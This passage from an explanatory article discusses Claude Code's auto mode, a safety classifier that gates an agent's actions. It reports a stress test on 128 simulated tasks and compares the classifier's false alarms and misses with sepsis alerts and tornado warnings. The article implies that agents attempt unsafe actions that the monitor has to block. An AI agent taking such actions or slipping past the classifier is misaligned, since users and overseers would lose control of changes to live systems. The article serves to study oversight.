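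Auto mode had only a small effect on whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks. Each request ran once, so the difference could be due to chance. Ji and colleagues tested one agent model on simulated systems in April 2026, and they warn against applying their figures to ordinary use. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects.

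The stress test matters more as auto mode spreads. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rarity, cost and time to act

The same error rates would have different consequences in a hospital, a storm and a coding session.

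| | Sepsis alerts | Tornado warnings | Blocks in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 2 to 7% of hospital stays | Very low, and dependent on how safe cases are counted | Unknown in ordinary use |
| Cost of a false alarm | A clinician's time and perhaps unnecessary treatment | Interrupted work and sheltering for everyone in the area | Usually one retry |
| Time to act | Often hours, sometimes none | Usually minutes | The action waits for the decision |
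| Effect of a response on the record | Treatment can change the diagnosis | Shelter changes casualties but not the storm | The blocked action remains available for review |

Sepsis is common enough for a hospital to collect thousands of cases, but every alert takes up doctors' and nurses' time. If the alert comes early enough, they can order tests before treating the patient. A family under a tornado warning has only minutes and cannot easily check the forecast. Sheltering unnecessarily for half an hour does little harm to most people, but the lost time adds up across a city.

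Claude Code can pause an action until the classifier has decided, so lead time matters less than it does for sepsis or tornadoes. Reviewers can judge whether a blocked command was dangerous by reading it, without running it. They could estimate the miss rate by reviewing a random sample of allowed actions, but the sample would have to be very large if dangerous actions are rare.

Quick retries also depend on keeping people out of most decisions. If agents across a large company took a million safe actions a day and every block alerted a person, a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent would produce 4,000 unnecessary alerts. At five minutes each, answering them would take more than 330 hours of work a day.
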